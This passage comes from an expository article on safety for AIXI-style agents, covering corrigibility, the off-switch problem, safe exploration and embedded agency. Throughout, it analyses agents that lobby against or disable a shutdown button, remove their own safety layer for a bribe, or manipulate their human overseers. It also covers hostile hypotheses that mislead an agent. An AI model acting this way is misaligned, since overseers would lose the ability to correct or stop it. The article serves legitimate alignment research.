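The compensating reward also depends on the agent's beliefs. Suppose an agent can change how it estimates probabilities. Under one estimate, the old reward function would have given 1 and the new one 0. Under another, both would have given 0. Before the correction, the agent has a motive to adopt the first estimate, whether or not it is accurate, because it makes the compensating reward larger. A second layer of compensating rewards can cancel this motive, but the simple argument that these rewards stay finite requires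 γ below 1/2, which means the agent puts more than half its total weight on the current cycle.

The wristband problem can also be solved without payments. The designers can make the drink reward depend on whether the guest would have had a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's ID. The robot can't manipulate this condition, because nothing it does can change what would have happened. But this also makes the method unsuitable for an off switch, because people want what they actually do to control the agent.

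### Holtman's safety layer

Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, built a version of the payment that the agent has a reason to preserve, and tested it in a simulated car factory where the agent can build ten cars per step. A petrol car scores 2 points until people press a button to stop petrol production, and −2 afterwards. An electric car always scores 1. People will press the button after six steps, but the agent can lobby for a delay by building one fewer car in a step. In the main version, one round of lobbying delays the button press by 0.6 steps. The agent loses 2 points by lobbying and gains about 6 from the delay, ignoring discounting, so it lobbies.

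Holtman first tried changing the scores. If electric cars score exactly 2 after the button is pressed, the lobbying stops. If they score 2.5, the agent lobbies for an earlier press. The designers would have to get the balance exactly right in advance. The safety layer instead has the agent calculate the balance when people press the button, using the same difference between old and new expected value as Armstrong's method. At every level of lobbying power that Holtman compared, the simulated agent with this layer built petrol cars for six steps, then switched to electric cars, and never lobbied.

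Holtman's agent is realistic in Everitt and colleagues' sense, and its reward function is part of the simulated world, so the agent can foresee what would happen if the layer were lost. Holtman proves that the agent acts exactly like one with the normal reward function until the button is pressed, and exactly like one with the shutdown function afterwards. The proof assumes that the agent can always preserve its reward function without giving up expected reward, and that nothing else in the world reacts to which reward function the agent contains.

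Both conditions can fail in a hostile world. Holtman imagines a cat that offers the agent extra petrol cars if it removes the layer. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six, removes the layer and goes back to lobbying. A penalty of 10,000 for changing the reward function raises the offer needed to about 5,000 cars. But with so large a penalty, the agent might devote many resources to protection from meteorites, and anyone could extort cars from it by making a barely credible threat to its reward function.

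The agent also plans almost as if nobody will ever press the button. In one simulation, it spent the last step before the press upgrading a petrol line that it would never use. It refused to give up one car to save the machinery it would need to make electric cars afterwards. Holtman fixed the machinery problem with another penalty, but the agent may still build machines that don't obey the button. For example, a separate machine that makes only petrol engines doesn't affect a score that counts finished cars. Holtman assumes that the agent will usually have its own reasons to keep control of such machines.

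A small incentive can also end the agent's indifference. When disabling the button raised car production by 1% for a single step, disabling it became one of the agent's best options. Holtman therefore recommends making the button physically hard to interfere with. The layer is a useful emergency stop for an agent whose goal might be wrong, but it doesn't give the agent the right goal.

### The dispute over assistance games

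In an assistance game, the agent has its own reason to accept correction. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* describes a game in which a human and an AI share a utility function that only the human knows, so the AI has to learn it by observing and interacting with the human. CIRL, short for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the older name for these games. In *Assistance Zero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues argue that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive that arises when developers train AI assistants on human feedback. They also note that researchers have explored these games only in simple settings, and they propose a way to scale them up.

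A small calculation shows when such an agent lets people stop it. Suppose the agent thinks that opening a valve is good, worth +1, with probability *p*, and otherwise bad, worth −1. The gardener can stop it, but judges wrongly with probability *e*. Opening the valve regardless is worth 2*p* − 1. Letting the gardener decide is worth

$$p(1-e)-(1-p)e=p-e.$$

The agent therefore defers only if the gardener is less likely to be wrong than the agent is (*e* < 1 − *p*). At *p* = 0.6, it defers to a gardener who is wrong 30% of the time. At *p* = 0.95, it overrules one who is wrong 10% of the time. This is sensible if *p* is accurate, but people most need an off switch when the agent is confident and mistaken.

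In *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)*, a 2026 post, Wyeth argues that an agent learning its goal from people may become competent before it cares about what they want, and from then on it has reason to resist their corrections. Human preferences are too complicated to write down, so the agent has to learn them. It can't learn them just by watching, because people want different things in different situations, and there are too many situations to cover. It has to try things and see how people respond, which takes competence. But an agent competent enough to do that can already interfere with the process that teaches it.

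Wyeth also argues that designers can't specify whose preferences the agent should learn. If they tell the agent to serve whoever has access to a certain terminal, it could seize the terminal and serve itself. Assistance games assume that the agent already identifies the right human, and that this human is perfectly rational or the designers can describe every departure from rationality. Wyeth concludes that assistance games assume perfect alignment to a fictional ideal agent.

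Defenders of assistance games reply that treating reward as a signal about what people want at least sets the right problem, even if stating that problem doesn't produce a safe agent. They add that an agent that plays the game optimally has no reason to rig its own learning. In the example of the gardener who wants either orchids or moss, an agent that knows it talked the gardener into answering "moss" learns nothing from the answer, so moss is still right with a probability of only 1/2. Persuading the gardener and growing moss is therefore worth 0.45, while asking honestly is worth 0.6. The agent expected 0.9 earlier only because its learning rule treated the answer as honest. In the same way, Everitt and Hutter's chess program fixes its sensor because *C* treats every reward as honest.

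The defenders are right about this, but their argument requires an accurate model of how people's words and actions depend on what they want, including after the agent has influenced them. Everitt and Hutter considered giving their agent an accurate model of its reward sensor. They wrote that this would probably solve the wireheading problem directly, but they feared the model would be too hard to define in most contexts. A person is harder to model than a sensor. Wyeth's objections are about the model of people, so the defenders' reply doesn't answer them.

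Wyeth's argument isn't a proof either, and Wyeth leaves a formal version to future research. Another option discussed in the post is to give the agent richer feedback than a reward, for example by reading its internal representations, but Wyeth warns that a competent misaligned agent would have an incentive to make itself hard to read. Wyeth doesn't think safe reinforcement learning is hopeless, and points to agents that are pessimistic about actions and situations they haven't explored.

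## Can the agent be kept from doing harm while it is still ignorant?

Even an agent with the right goal can do harm if it is wrong about the world. Suppose the greenhouse agent's reward is the share of plants that get water in each cycle, and nobody can tamper with that reward. The left lever waters a fifth of the plants, so pulling it earns a reward of 0.2 per cycle. The right lever, which the agent has never tried, would water them all. Whether the other plants survive depends on what the agent believes about the right lever.

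### A prior that forbids experiments

Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that a universal prior can keep AIXI on a bad policy forever. Their "dogmatic prior" works for any computable policy, such as "always pull left". It combines ξ, the ordinary mixture of all hypotheses, with a second environment, ν. This second environment behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent pulls left, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent pulls right. The prior gives ν a weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number. The agent's belief in ν is then 1/(1 + ε). If ε is 0.1, its belief is 10/11 in ν and 1/11 in ξ.

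While the agent pulls left, ν and ξ predict the same percepts, so Bayes' rule never changes these shares. On a scale where the highest possible value is 1, the value of pulling right is at most

$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 0+\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 1<\varepsilon .$$

With ε = 0.1, this is about 0.09. Pulling the left lever is worth about 0.2, so the agent never pulls the right one and never learns that the threat was empty. It would try the right lever only if it came to expect almost nothing from the left.

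A dogmatic prior is still a legitimate universal prior, since it gives every environment some positive weight. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* extends the proof to hypothesis classes that don't contain ξ, by pairing each environment with a much more heavily weighted twin that punishes deviation from the policy. If AIXI earns a reward for every bit it predicts correctly, a dogmatic prior can make it follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing. An agent that maximizes only its next reward avoids this problem, because later punishment doesn't affect its choices.

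One reply is that only a perverse choice of the universal machine *U* produces such a prior, and designers should choose a natural machine instead. Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of "natural". Requiring the chosen machine to imitate a reference machine with a short interpreter doesn't help much, because for ε = 0.1 the dogmatic machine needs only four extra bits to do so. Also requiring a short interpreter in the other direction would exclude complicated dogmas, but not simple ones such as "always pull left", and someone would still have to choose the reference machine.

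### Why enough exploration leads into traps

The obvious remedy is to make the agent explore more than its prior would lead it to. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws an environment at random from its current beliefs, acts optimally for that environment for a while, and then draws again. The greenhouse agent would eventually draw an environment in which the right lever is better, and try that lever. In every computable environment, the average gap between the value a Thompson sampling agent achieves and the best value achievable from its current position shrinks to zero. Agents with a guarantee of this kind are called asymptotically optimal.

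In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove that an asymptotically optimal agent will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated if no course of action in the true environment leads to nearly maximal reward forever.

An asymptotically optimal agent must keep trying everything. Suppose it tries some plan only five times, although the opportunity keeps coming up. Another computable environment matches the true one, except that a sixth try brings maximal reward forever. The agent sees the same history in both environments, so it never makes the sixth try in the second one and never gets that reward. It is therefore not asymptotically optimal there, which contradicts the guarantee.

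Second, some of the things the agent tries are fatal. If a plan has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving 500 attempts is 0.99<sup>500</sup>, which is less than 1%. With endless attempts, the chance of survival is zero. The agent can survive only if it eventually becomes unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, because an agent that can act freely in the real world can usually find some way to destroy itself.

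The guarantee doesn't rule this out, because it compares the agent's performance only with what the agent can still achieve. An agent at the bottom of a cliff counts as optimal if nothing it could do there would earn more reward. One of the paper's authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, and it bothered him that he could never find out.

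In this light, it seems reasonable that AIXI may stop exploring. In an example from the same paper, one action always gives a reward of 1/2. Another gives nothing before some unknown step and 1 from then on, and the agent thinks this step is as likely to come as not. With γ = 0.9, trying the second action at the start raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. After a failed attempt at step 100, the chance that the action will ever give a reward is only 1 in 103, and another attempt isn't worth the lost reward. But AIXI's caution comes entirely from its prior. Some priors keep it from disastrous actions, while others keep it from beneficial ones or might lead it to disaster.

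### Hostile hypotheses

A dogmatic prior requires an odd choice of machine, but Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that even an ordinary universal prior may contain hostile hypotheses. Xu (2020) explains the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. Some short programs simulate entire universes. Conway's Game of Life, for example, has only a few rules for switching squares on a grid on and off, yet it can produce rich patterns. Beings with preferences might evolve in some of these universes. They could work out that agents elsewhere make decisions using the universal prior, and write a copy of such an agent's percepts in their own universe. A program that simulates their universe and reads out the copy is then one of the agent's hypotheses. The beings would have a reason to keep the copy accurate until an important decision, then change it so that the agent acts as they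 wish.

Whether this matters depends on which program is shorter, and nobody knows. The honest program has to describe our universe and the agent's place in it, while the hostile one has to describe a simpler universe and the place where the beings write. If the hostile program is ten bits shorter, it has 1,024 times the weight of the honest one for as long as its predictions are accurate. Its first false prediction eliminates it, but by then the decision may already have led the agent into a trap. If the hostile program is 20 bits longer, it has less than a millionth of the honest program's weight and can affect only decisions between nearly tied options.

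A hostile hypothesis can also prevent its own refutation, as the dogmatic prior does. A comment on the forum post *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* suggests that giving such a hypothesis too much prior weight could leave AIXI permanently and badly wrong about where its reward comes from.

In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) gives the argument some credence after earlier doubting it. Solomonoff's prior doesn't favour hypotheses in which a computer inside the world is making the predictions, although any real predictor is such a computer. Wyeth thinks an attacker might be able to exploit this mistake, but still has many reservations. Any real machine would also have to approximate the prior, and the argument may not apply to the approximation. A reader of Wyeth's post replies that one can study a cut-off version of the prior, which gives equal weight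 to all programs up to a certain length and running time. The number of prediction errors would still have a similar bound. The limit on running time might exclude programs that simulate universes. However, a bound on the number of errors is not much comfort by itself, because one error at the wrong moment could be enough to cause harm.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

An agent that can't explore safely on its own can let someone else explore for it. Cohen, Catt and Hutter propose an agent called Mentee, which sometimes lets a mentor (a trusted person or policy) choose its actions. Mentee is more likely to defer when it expects to learn more from the mentor's next actions. The amount to learn is finite, so the probability of deferring falls to zero. In the long run, Mentee earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

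They tested it in a grid of 100 cells with walls, reward dispensers and inescapable traps that deducted 30 points per step. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than the mentor and each of three agents that explored for themselves until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor in about 7% of steps.

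The mentor has to avoid disasters but doesn't have to recognise them. A pilot, for example, may never perform a fatal sequence of manoeuvres because it would never occur to them. However, only Mentee's exploration is safe. The rest of the time it maximises expected reward as AIXI does, and it can still fall into a trap if it is confident about a situation but wrong.

### Planning for the worst plausible model

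Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, make the agent cautious at those other times too. At each step, the agent ranks its models of the world by their current weight and takes them from the top until they cover more than a fraction β of its belief. It then chooses the policy whose lowest value across these models is highest. This agent is pessimistic about which model is true, whereas the worst-case valuation by the Choquet integral was pessimistic only about missing probability.

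Suppose that the greenhouse agent finds a new valve and has three models of what it does.

| Model | Share of belief | Value of using the familiar lever | Value of opening the new valve |
|---|---|---|---|
| The valve waters more plants | 90% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| The valve floods the greenhouse | 8% | 0.6 | 0 |
| The valve does the same as the lever | 2% | 0.6 | 0.6 |

AIXI would open the valve, which has an expected value of about 0.82. A pessimistic agent with β = 0.85 would too, because the first model alone accounts for enough of its belief. With β = 0.95, the agent also has to consider the flood, which makes the valve's worst-case value 0, so it uses the lever.

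To decide whether to ask the mentor, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs and calculates what the mentor would earn in that world. It asks the mentor if this value is higher than the agent's own worst-case value plus a random positive number. For example, if the mentor would earn 0.9, the agent's worst-case value is 0.6 and the random number is spread evenly between 0 and 2, there is a 15% chance that the agent asks. It also asks whenever its worst-case value is 0.

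In the long run, this agent earns at least as much as the mentor, and the probability that it asks falls to zero. Cohen and Hutter's main safety result is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an event that has never happened before. To see why, let *E* be any event, such as a flood, and let μ be the true world. Let μ<sub>E</sub> be a copy of the true world in which every reward is 0 once *E* has happened. Until then, μ and μ<sub>E</sub> predict the same percepts, so no evidence can separate them. A dogmatic prior exploits the same fact to keep AIXI on a bad policy, but here it protects the greenhouse. If β is high enough, μ<sub>E</sub> is always among the models the agent considers, and any action that triggers *E* has a worst-case value of 0. The agent therefore picks another action or, if every action has a worst-case value of 0, asks the mentor. The probability that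 it ever triggers *E* for the first time is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)},$$

where *w*(μ<sub>E</sub>) is the starting weight of μ<sub>E</sub>.

The designers don't have to define *E* or even think of it, but the agent has to be extremely pessimistic. If μ<sub>E</sub> starts with a weight of 2<sup>−20</sup>, keeping the risk below 1% requires β to be within about a hundred-millionth of 1. A real description of the world would be far longer than 20 bits, so β would have to be even closer to 1. Letting the mentor make all the decisions at first would help, because the true world would gain weight. The theorem also assumes that the true world is one of the agent's models, that real rewards never fall below some positive minimum, and that a program can recognise *E* from the history within a time limit set by the hypothesis class.

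The mentor must never cause the catastrophe, even from situations that the agent has created. This is harder than it sounds, as one of Cohen and Hutter's examples shows. A mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, although heads always gives a reward of 1 and tails only 1/2. The agent learns to choose heads more often. Let *E* be the moment at which an observer becomes 99% sure that the choices don't come from a fair coin. *E* would probably never happen if the mentor always chose, but with the agent it is certain to happen, whatever the value of β. If *E* is simple enough for the safety theorem to apply and β is close to 1, the agent brings the observer almost to 99% certainty, and one of the mentor's fair tosses then probably brings the observer to 99%.

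The example also shows that the agent can outperform its mentor. But it loses access to anything new, because if μ<sub>E</sub> has enough weight, the agent avoids a first bumper harvest as readily as a first flood. Cohen and Hutter offer no practical algorithm and no bound on how long the agent takes to catch up with the mentor.

### Caring only about the current episode

Another approach is to limit what the agent has to gain. BoMAI, the agent that works in a sealed room with a human operator, maximises reward only until the door opens, so power outside the room is of no use to it. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, point out a gap in this argument. The agent has to learn what determines its reward, and if nobody has ever tampered with the computer's memory, all the evidence fits both the hypothesis that its reward is the number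 the operator types and the hypothesis that it is the number stored in memory. An agent that settled on the second hypothesis could try to trick the operator into starting some process outside the room that later changes the memory.

They deal with this through the prior. Each hypothesis is a program that can use unlimited memory between episodes but only a fixed number of memory cells during an episode. Each of those cells multiplies the hypothesis's weight by a factor below 1. If a model's reward for the current episode doesn't depend on the agent's effects on the outside world, the model can keep that world frozen while the door is shut and catch up afterwards, when using memory doesn't reduce its weight. If the reward does depend on those effects, the model has to track the outside world during the episode. If this takes 50 more cells and each cell halves the weight, the model's weight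 falls by a factor of 2<sup>50</sup>.

Cohen and colleagues prove that as the penalty becomes more severe, the probability that BoMAI eventually plans only with harmless models approaches 1. The proof assumes that every accurate but harmful model needs more memory during an episode than the true one. To support this assumption, they found that the better-performing agents on a public leaderboard of reinforcement learning tasks used more memory in larger environments. This evidence is weak because a larger game environment is not much like the world outside a sealed room.

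A human mentor also explores on BoMAI's behalf, for whole episodes at a time, and BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. The mentor can leave once people are satisfied with BoMAI's performance, though further improvement is then not guaranteed. However, every task has to fit into one episode, and the operator has to be able to judge the result. One proposed way around the second limit is to ask BoMAI for a solution in one episode and for the best argument against it in the next, so that operators become better judges.

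Until BoMAI has learned enough to discard the harmful models, people have to rely on the walls of the room and on the agent's inability to talk the operator into doing something harmful.

### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) returns to an agent that maximises expected reward over its whole future, and makes it cautious by changing the rewards it considers possible. Actual rewards are always between 0 and 1, but the agent's hypotheses include rewards as low as −*L*, where *L* is a large number. Once the agent has learned to expect high rewards, it sees little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new.

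Let *L* be 1,000, and suppose that the agent earns 0.9 per step. It discovers a scheme that would normally earn 1 per step, but has probability *p* of earning −1,000 per step forever instead. The scheme's expected reward is 1 − 1,001*p* per step, so the agent adopts it only if *p* is below about one in 10,000.

The agent normally takes the action with the highest expected reward under the universal prior. A mentor takes over in two situations:

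- If the best value the agent can expect falls to −1 or below, a mentor chooses the next action.
- At step *t*, with probability *t*<sup>−1/3</sup>, the agent picks one of its mentors at random to act for the next ln *t*/(6(1 − γ)) steps.

The first rule is for safety. The second lets the agent learn what the mentors can do. With γ = 0.95, a mentor takes over at the millionth step with a probability of 1% and acts for about 46 steps. These periods get longer because some strategies pay off only late. They also become rarer, and the expected number of exploratory mentor steps in the first *T* steps is at most

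$$\frac{T^{2/3}\ln T}{4(1-\gamma)}.$$

As a share of all steps, the limit approaches zero, but slowly. With γ = 0.95, it is 69% of the first million steps, 10% of the first billion and 1.4% of the first trillion.

The expected number of safety deferrals has a limit that doesn't grow with time at all:

$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{w_\mu},$$

where *w*<sub>μ</sub> is the starting weight of the true world. Whenever the agent takes the risk of a negative reward seriously and none arrives, the hypotheses that predicted it lose weight to the true world. This can happen only so often before the true world has gained all the weight it can. With *L* = 1,000, γ = 0.95 and a starting weight of 2<sup>−100</sup>, the limit is about 1.4 million steps over the agent's entire life.

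Ebtekar and Cohen also prove that the agent keeps up with its best mentor. For any margin, the expected number of steps at which it falls short by more than that margin grows slightly faster than *T*<sup>2/3</sup>. As with asymptotic optimality, the comparison starts from the agent's current situation.

The safety theorem uses a precise measure of novelty. Imagine a program that reads the agent's history as it unfolds and stops at one particular moment, such as "the first time the humidity passes 90%". The shorter the program, the more novel the moment. For any such program, one of the agent's hypotheses is that the world carries on as usual until the program stops, then gives −*L* forever. The agent's past can't refute this hypothesis, because the program has only just stopped. If the hypotheses of this kind have a combined share *s* of the agent's belief, the agent can expect a value of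 at most

$$1-(L+1)\,s .$$

This is −1 or lower once *s* reaches 2/(*L* + 1), and then a mentor takes over. The agent also looks ahead to moments its actions would lead to, and avoids those in which it would lose this much.

It follows that if *E* is an event that a program of *K* bits can recognise from the history, and

$$L\ge 2^{K+C}$$

for some fixed constant *C*, then the agent never triggers *E* before one of its mentors has. This holds with certainty, whereas the 2020 agent's guarantee holds only with high probability. Nor does the required *L* depend on how complicated the world is, as the required β did. One accident by a mentor doesn't necessarily free the agent to repeat it. With a larger *L*, the event has to happen many times before the agent will trigger it.

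But each additional bit in the description of *E* doubles the required *L*. The limit on safety deferrals grows in proportion to *L*, and the performance guarantee weakens faster, because the bound on the agent's total shortfall, measured in squared differences, includes the term 6(*L* + 1)<sup>2</sup>*T*<sup>2/3</sup>. If *L* is 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, this term alone is larger than any possible shortfall until *T* reaches about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup>. The agent might do far better than the bound guarantees, but Ebtekar and Cohen report no experiments, and they write that tests are needed to see whether any setting is both safe and useful.

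The mentors need to know one safe action whenever the agent calls on them, including in situations that they would never have got into themselves. They don't have to recognise every dangerous action, and the agent can learn from several mentors with different strengths. But a large enough *L* also stops the agent from achieving any easily described result that is beyond all of them, such as getting every plant in the greenhouse to flower at once, if no mentor can do that. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more capable or adventurous mentors, if someone can verify that they are safe. Like AIXI, the agent is incomputable.

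The agent might also build a successor without the same restrictions, and a mentor who takes over the original agent may be unable to stop the successor. Building a successor is also an event, so a large enough *L* would prevent it, provided that a short program can recognise it and no mentor has already done it. But if a mentor regularly writes and runs software, a program that distinguishes this from building a successor may be very long.

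## What goes wrong when AIXI is part of the world it acts on?

All the agents described so far, including the cautious ones, compute their actions outside the greenhouse. A real agent would be an embedded agent, a physical part of the world it models and acts on. Its computer might sit on a shelf under the pots, where a flood would soak it and anyone who opened it could change what it computes.

Critics have drawn three conclusions from AIXI's dualism. The first is that AIXI can't represent its own destruction or alteration. This has been argued for but not proved, and there is a partial answer to it. The second is that no world containing an AIXI is among its hypotheses, which has been proved. The third is that AIXI can't treat its own reasoning as a process running in the world. This is true by definition, but it is doubtful how much it matters.

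### The anvil problem

*The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) develops Yudkowsky's argument that a physical AIXI might drop an anvil on its own head. AIXI would expect to survive. If it had noticed grit on its camera lens, it might even expect to see more clearly once the anvil had knocked the lens away.

Contrary to part of this argument, AIXI can expect its percepts to stop. Wyeth pointed out in a comment under Bensinger's post that AIXI's hypotheses include programs that stop producing output, which is usually interpreted as death. A program that prints a black picture and a reward of 0 forever after the anvil lands would have the same effect on AIXI's choices. It is an open question how much weight AIXI gives such programs.

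Bensinger expects programs that stop to get very little weight, because an instruction to stop makes a program longer and nothing in AIXI's past favours the longer version. If the instruction takes 20 bits, the program that stops has about a millionth of the weight of the one that carries on. Say the robot earns a reward of 0.6 per cycle and assigns a 1 in 1,000 chance to dropping the anvil raising this to 1. If it assigns a one in a million chance to the reward falling to 0 instead, the expected gain is 0.0004 per cycle and the expected loss is 0.0000006, so it drops the anvil. If it puts the chance of falling to 0 at 1%, the expected loss is 0.006, which is larger than the gain, so it doesn't drop the anvil.

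A commenter on the post doubted that the program that predicts continued camera input is shorter. A program that simulates the room's physics and reads off what reaches the robot's input wires will print blanks after the anvil lands without extra instructions. It would need extra code to describe a camera that survives. This seems at least as plausible as Bensinger's estimate, but neither side has a proof.

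Bensinger also considers training AIXI with punishments that grow as it lifts an anvil or nears a cliff. AIXI would then learn when people punish it, not what destroys it, so it would have no reason to avoid a danger that people overlook. It would also learn that punishments come when a hand is near the punishment button, and would have reason to test the cliff edge once nobody is there. If its job is to rescue climbers, people also couldn't punish it every time it approached a cliff.

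An agent can learn more from near misses. Another commenter imagined AIXI running on several linked machines in different places. Whenever someone destroys one of them, AIXI stops receiving data from that place and can no longer act there, so it could learn to protect the rest. Wyeth reports in the same thread that Hutter doesn't expect the anvil problem to matter in practice. An agent that writes on paper can see its own hand holding the pen, and will build a model of its hardware in this way. However, the model might leave out the part that produces and stores the agent's choices, which is where the harder half of the problem lies.

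### When something else picks the action

AIXI plans as if it will choose all its own later actions. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) shows the problem with this using the example of a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site. In some rooms, radiation flips bits in the robot's computer and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly.

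Suppose a robot controlled by AIXI earns 10 for cleaning a radioactive room, but on half of its visits a flipped bit makes it spill the waste, which loses 10. Cleaning a safe room always earns 4. A visit to the radioactive room is therefore worth 0 on average. But AIXI's history records each spill as an action, so AIXI learns that cleaning the room earns 10 and spilling loses 10. It plans to clean, so it values the radioactive room at 10 and chooses it over the safe one.

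Wyeth and Hutter's remedy is a variant that Wyeth now calls hardened AIXI, after electronics built to withstand radiation. It ignores the actions on record. Instead, it works out from its percepts what it would have chosen at each step, and uses those choices as its history:

$$\pi_{\text{hard}}(a_1e_1\ldots a_{t-1}e_{t-1})=\pi_{\text{AIXI}}(a^*_1e_1\ldots a^*_{t-1}e_{t-1})$$

Here π is a policy, and *a*\*<sub>k</sub> is the action AIXI would have chosen at step *k*, given the earlier recalculated actions and the percepts. In the recalculated history, the robot chose to clean on every visit, and cleaning yielded +10 half the time and −10 the other half. The robot now values the radioactive room at 0 and goes to the safe one.

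Wyeth proved a general version of this. Let μ be the true world, and let *f* be a rule by which something in the world replaces the agent's chosen action with another. Let μ<sub>f</sub> be a world in which the same interference is simply part of the rules of the game. Then

$$V^{\,f\circ\pi_{\text{hard}}}_{\mu}=V^{\,\pi_{\text{AIXI}}}_{\mu_f},$$

so hardened AIXI under interference earns exactly what AIXI would earn in μ<sub>f</sub>. If the interference is computable, μ<sub>f</sub> is an ordinary hypothesis that AIXI can learn about.

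The step from here to anvils is informal. Engineers would first make small, nondestructive changes to the computer while the agent also learns about the outside world. The simplest explanation of what the agent sees would then be that physical changes to a certain machine change which actions take effect. Under the same physics, an anvil dropped on the machine would interfere permanently, so the agent would keep anvils away. It still couldn't believe that its choices come from the machine, but it would treat the machine as something that can alter or block their effects, which is probably enough for avoiding anvils.

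The repair relies on an undamaged record of percepts and a correct recalculation. A real machine could only approximate AIXI. After an upgrade, it might recalculate its past actions, find that the ones it took were worse, and attribute the difference to interference. It might then seek more computing power to reduce this supposed interference. Wyeth considers this possible but hasn't been able to prove it.

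### Worlds that contain another AIXI

AIXI is guaranteed to learn the value of its own policy only if its prior gives positive weight to the process that generates its history, a condition called a grain of truth. This condition fails if the agent shares its world with a second AIXI and can show that second agent any series of percepts. Since AIXI is incomputable, no program predicts all the second agent's responses, so the true environment is missing from the first agent's hypotheses. The condition also fails in a world that contains the agent's own computer.

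Limiting the agent's computation doesn't restore the condition. Soares considers a predictor that uses only programs shorter than *l* bits that run for at most *t* steps per turn. Running all of them takes more than *t* steps, so a program that simulates a world containing the predictor must also take more than *t* steps. The predictor therefore assigns probability zero to its own existence. AIXI*tl*, Hutter's computable version of AIXI, has the same problem, since its running time is on the order of *t* · 2<sup>*l*</sup>. With *l* = 1,000, that is about 10<sup>301</sup> times the *t* steps allowed for each program.

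The agent may still predict its neighbour well, because its hypothesis class contains many programs that approximate an AIXI. People often predict each other in a similar way, without simulating each other's brains. But the agent no longer has a guarantee, because no theorem limits how often or how badly those approximations go wrong.

### Reasoning that the world runs

Soares illustrates the last of the three claims with the "Heating Up game". An agent faces a box of ten prizes. It can take one prize, or run a very long computation to crack the box open and take all ten. A thermometer in the box detects heat from the agent's computer, and if the agent gets too hot, the box destroys every prize. No environment in AIXI's sense can describe this game, because such environments respond only to the agent's actions, and the heat depends on how the agent arrived at its action.

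Wyeth replies that overheating isn't a very good example. If an approximation of AIXI controls which computations its hardware runs, it will learn how they affect the thermometer, just as it learns the effects of any other action. If it doesn't control them, the test is unfair, but it can still learn from experience when it is likely to heat up. This reply deals with heat, as long as the designers make starting a long computation one of the agent's actions, but it doesn't provide a general theory of agents whose reasoning happens inside the world they act on.

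Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, divide the work of building such a theory into four overlapping subproblems:

- **Decision theory** asks what it means for an agent to compare its options when its choice is one more fact about the world. The five-and-ten problem, described below, is an example.
- **Embedded world-models** must fit inside an agent that is smaller than the world. The greenhouse computer can't store the position of every atom in the greenhouse, because those atoms include the ones in its own memory.
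- **Robust delegation** concerns an agent that builds a more intelligent successor. It decides what the successor will be like, but from then on the successor can outwit it.
- **Subsystem alignment** is the problem of keeping an agent's parts from working against the whole. If an agent that wants to save the world sets up a part whose only task is to make money, that part may propose plans that make more money by destroying the world.

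In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that knows its own source code can take either $5 or $10. It searches for proofs about what each choice would bring, takes the $5 if it can prove that this brings more, and otherwise takes the $10. Consider the statement "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0." If a proof of it existed, the agent would find it and take the $5. Both halves would then be true, the second because logicians count an "if" sentence as true whenever its condition is false. So if the statement were provable, it would be true. By Löb's theorem, whenever one can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, the statement is provable. An agent that searches for long enough therefore finds the proof and takes the $5.

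AIXI never has this trouble, because it can run a program with either action as input and see the output. It can do this only because it is not part of the program.

### Joint AIXI

Soares, Demski and Garrabrant have all worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where researchers often criticized AIXI's dualism but rarely stated their criticisms as theorems. Wyeth's series *AIXI Agent foundations* aims to make these criticisms rigorous, and Wyeth expects that many of the faults can be repaired or don't arise in practice. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) starts with the most obvious repair, which is to have the agent predict its own actions by the same rules it uses to predict its percepts.

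They call the result joint AIXI. AIXI's hypotheses take the actions as input and predict only percepts. Joint AIXI's hypotheses predict the whole sequence of actions and percepts, *a*<sub>1</sub>*e*<sub>1</sub>*a*<sub>2</sub>*e*<sub>2</sub> and so on, and a single universal distribution ξ<sub>U</sub> mixes them. To evaluate an action, joint AIXI works out how likely each percept would be if the sequence continued with that action:

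$$\xi_U(e_t\mid h_{<t}\,a_t)=\frac{\xi_U(h_{<t}\,a_t\,e_t)}{\xi_U(h_{<t}\,a_t)}$$

It then plans ahead as AIXI does.

Joint AIXI treats its own actions as evidence. Suppose it has two hypotheses with equal weight. Under one, the agent pulls the right lever 10% of the time, and the lever pays out 20% of the time. Under the other, both figures are 90%. AIXI would average the two payout rates and expect 0.55 from the right lever. For joint AIXI, pulling the right lever would raise the probability of the second hypothesis to 90%, so it expects 0.1 · 0.2 + 0.9 · 0.9 = 0.83. This is a form of evidential decision theory, which rates an action by the outcomes the agent should expect given that it takes that action. It can help an agent that is playing against a copy of itself, since the agent's own choice is good evidence of what the copy will do.

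### An environment that copies the action

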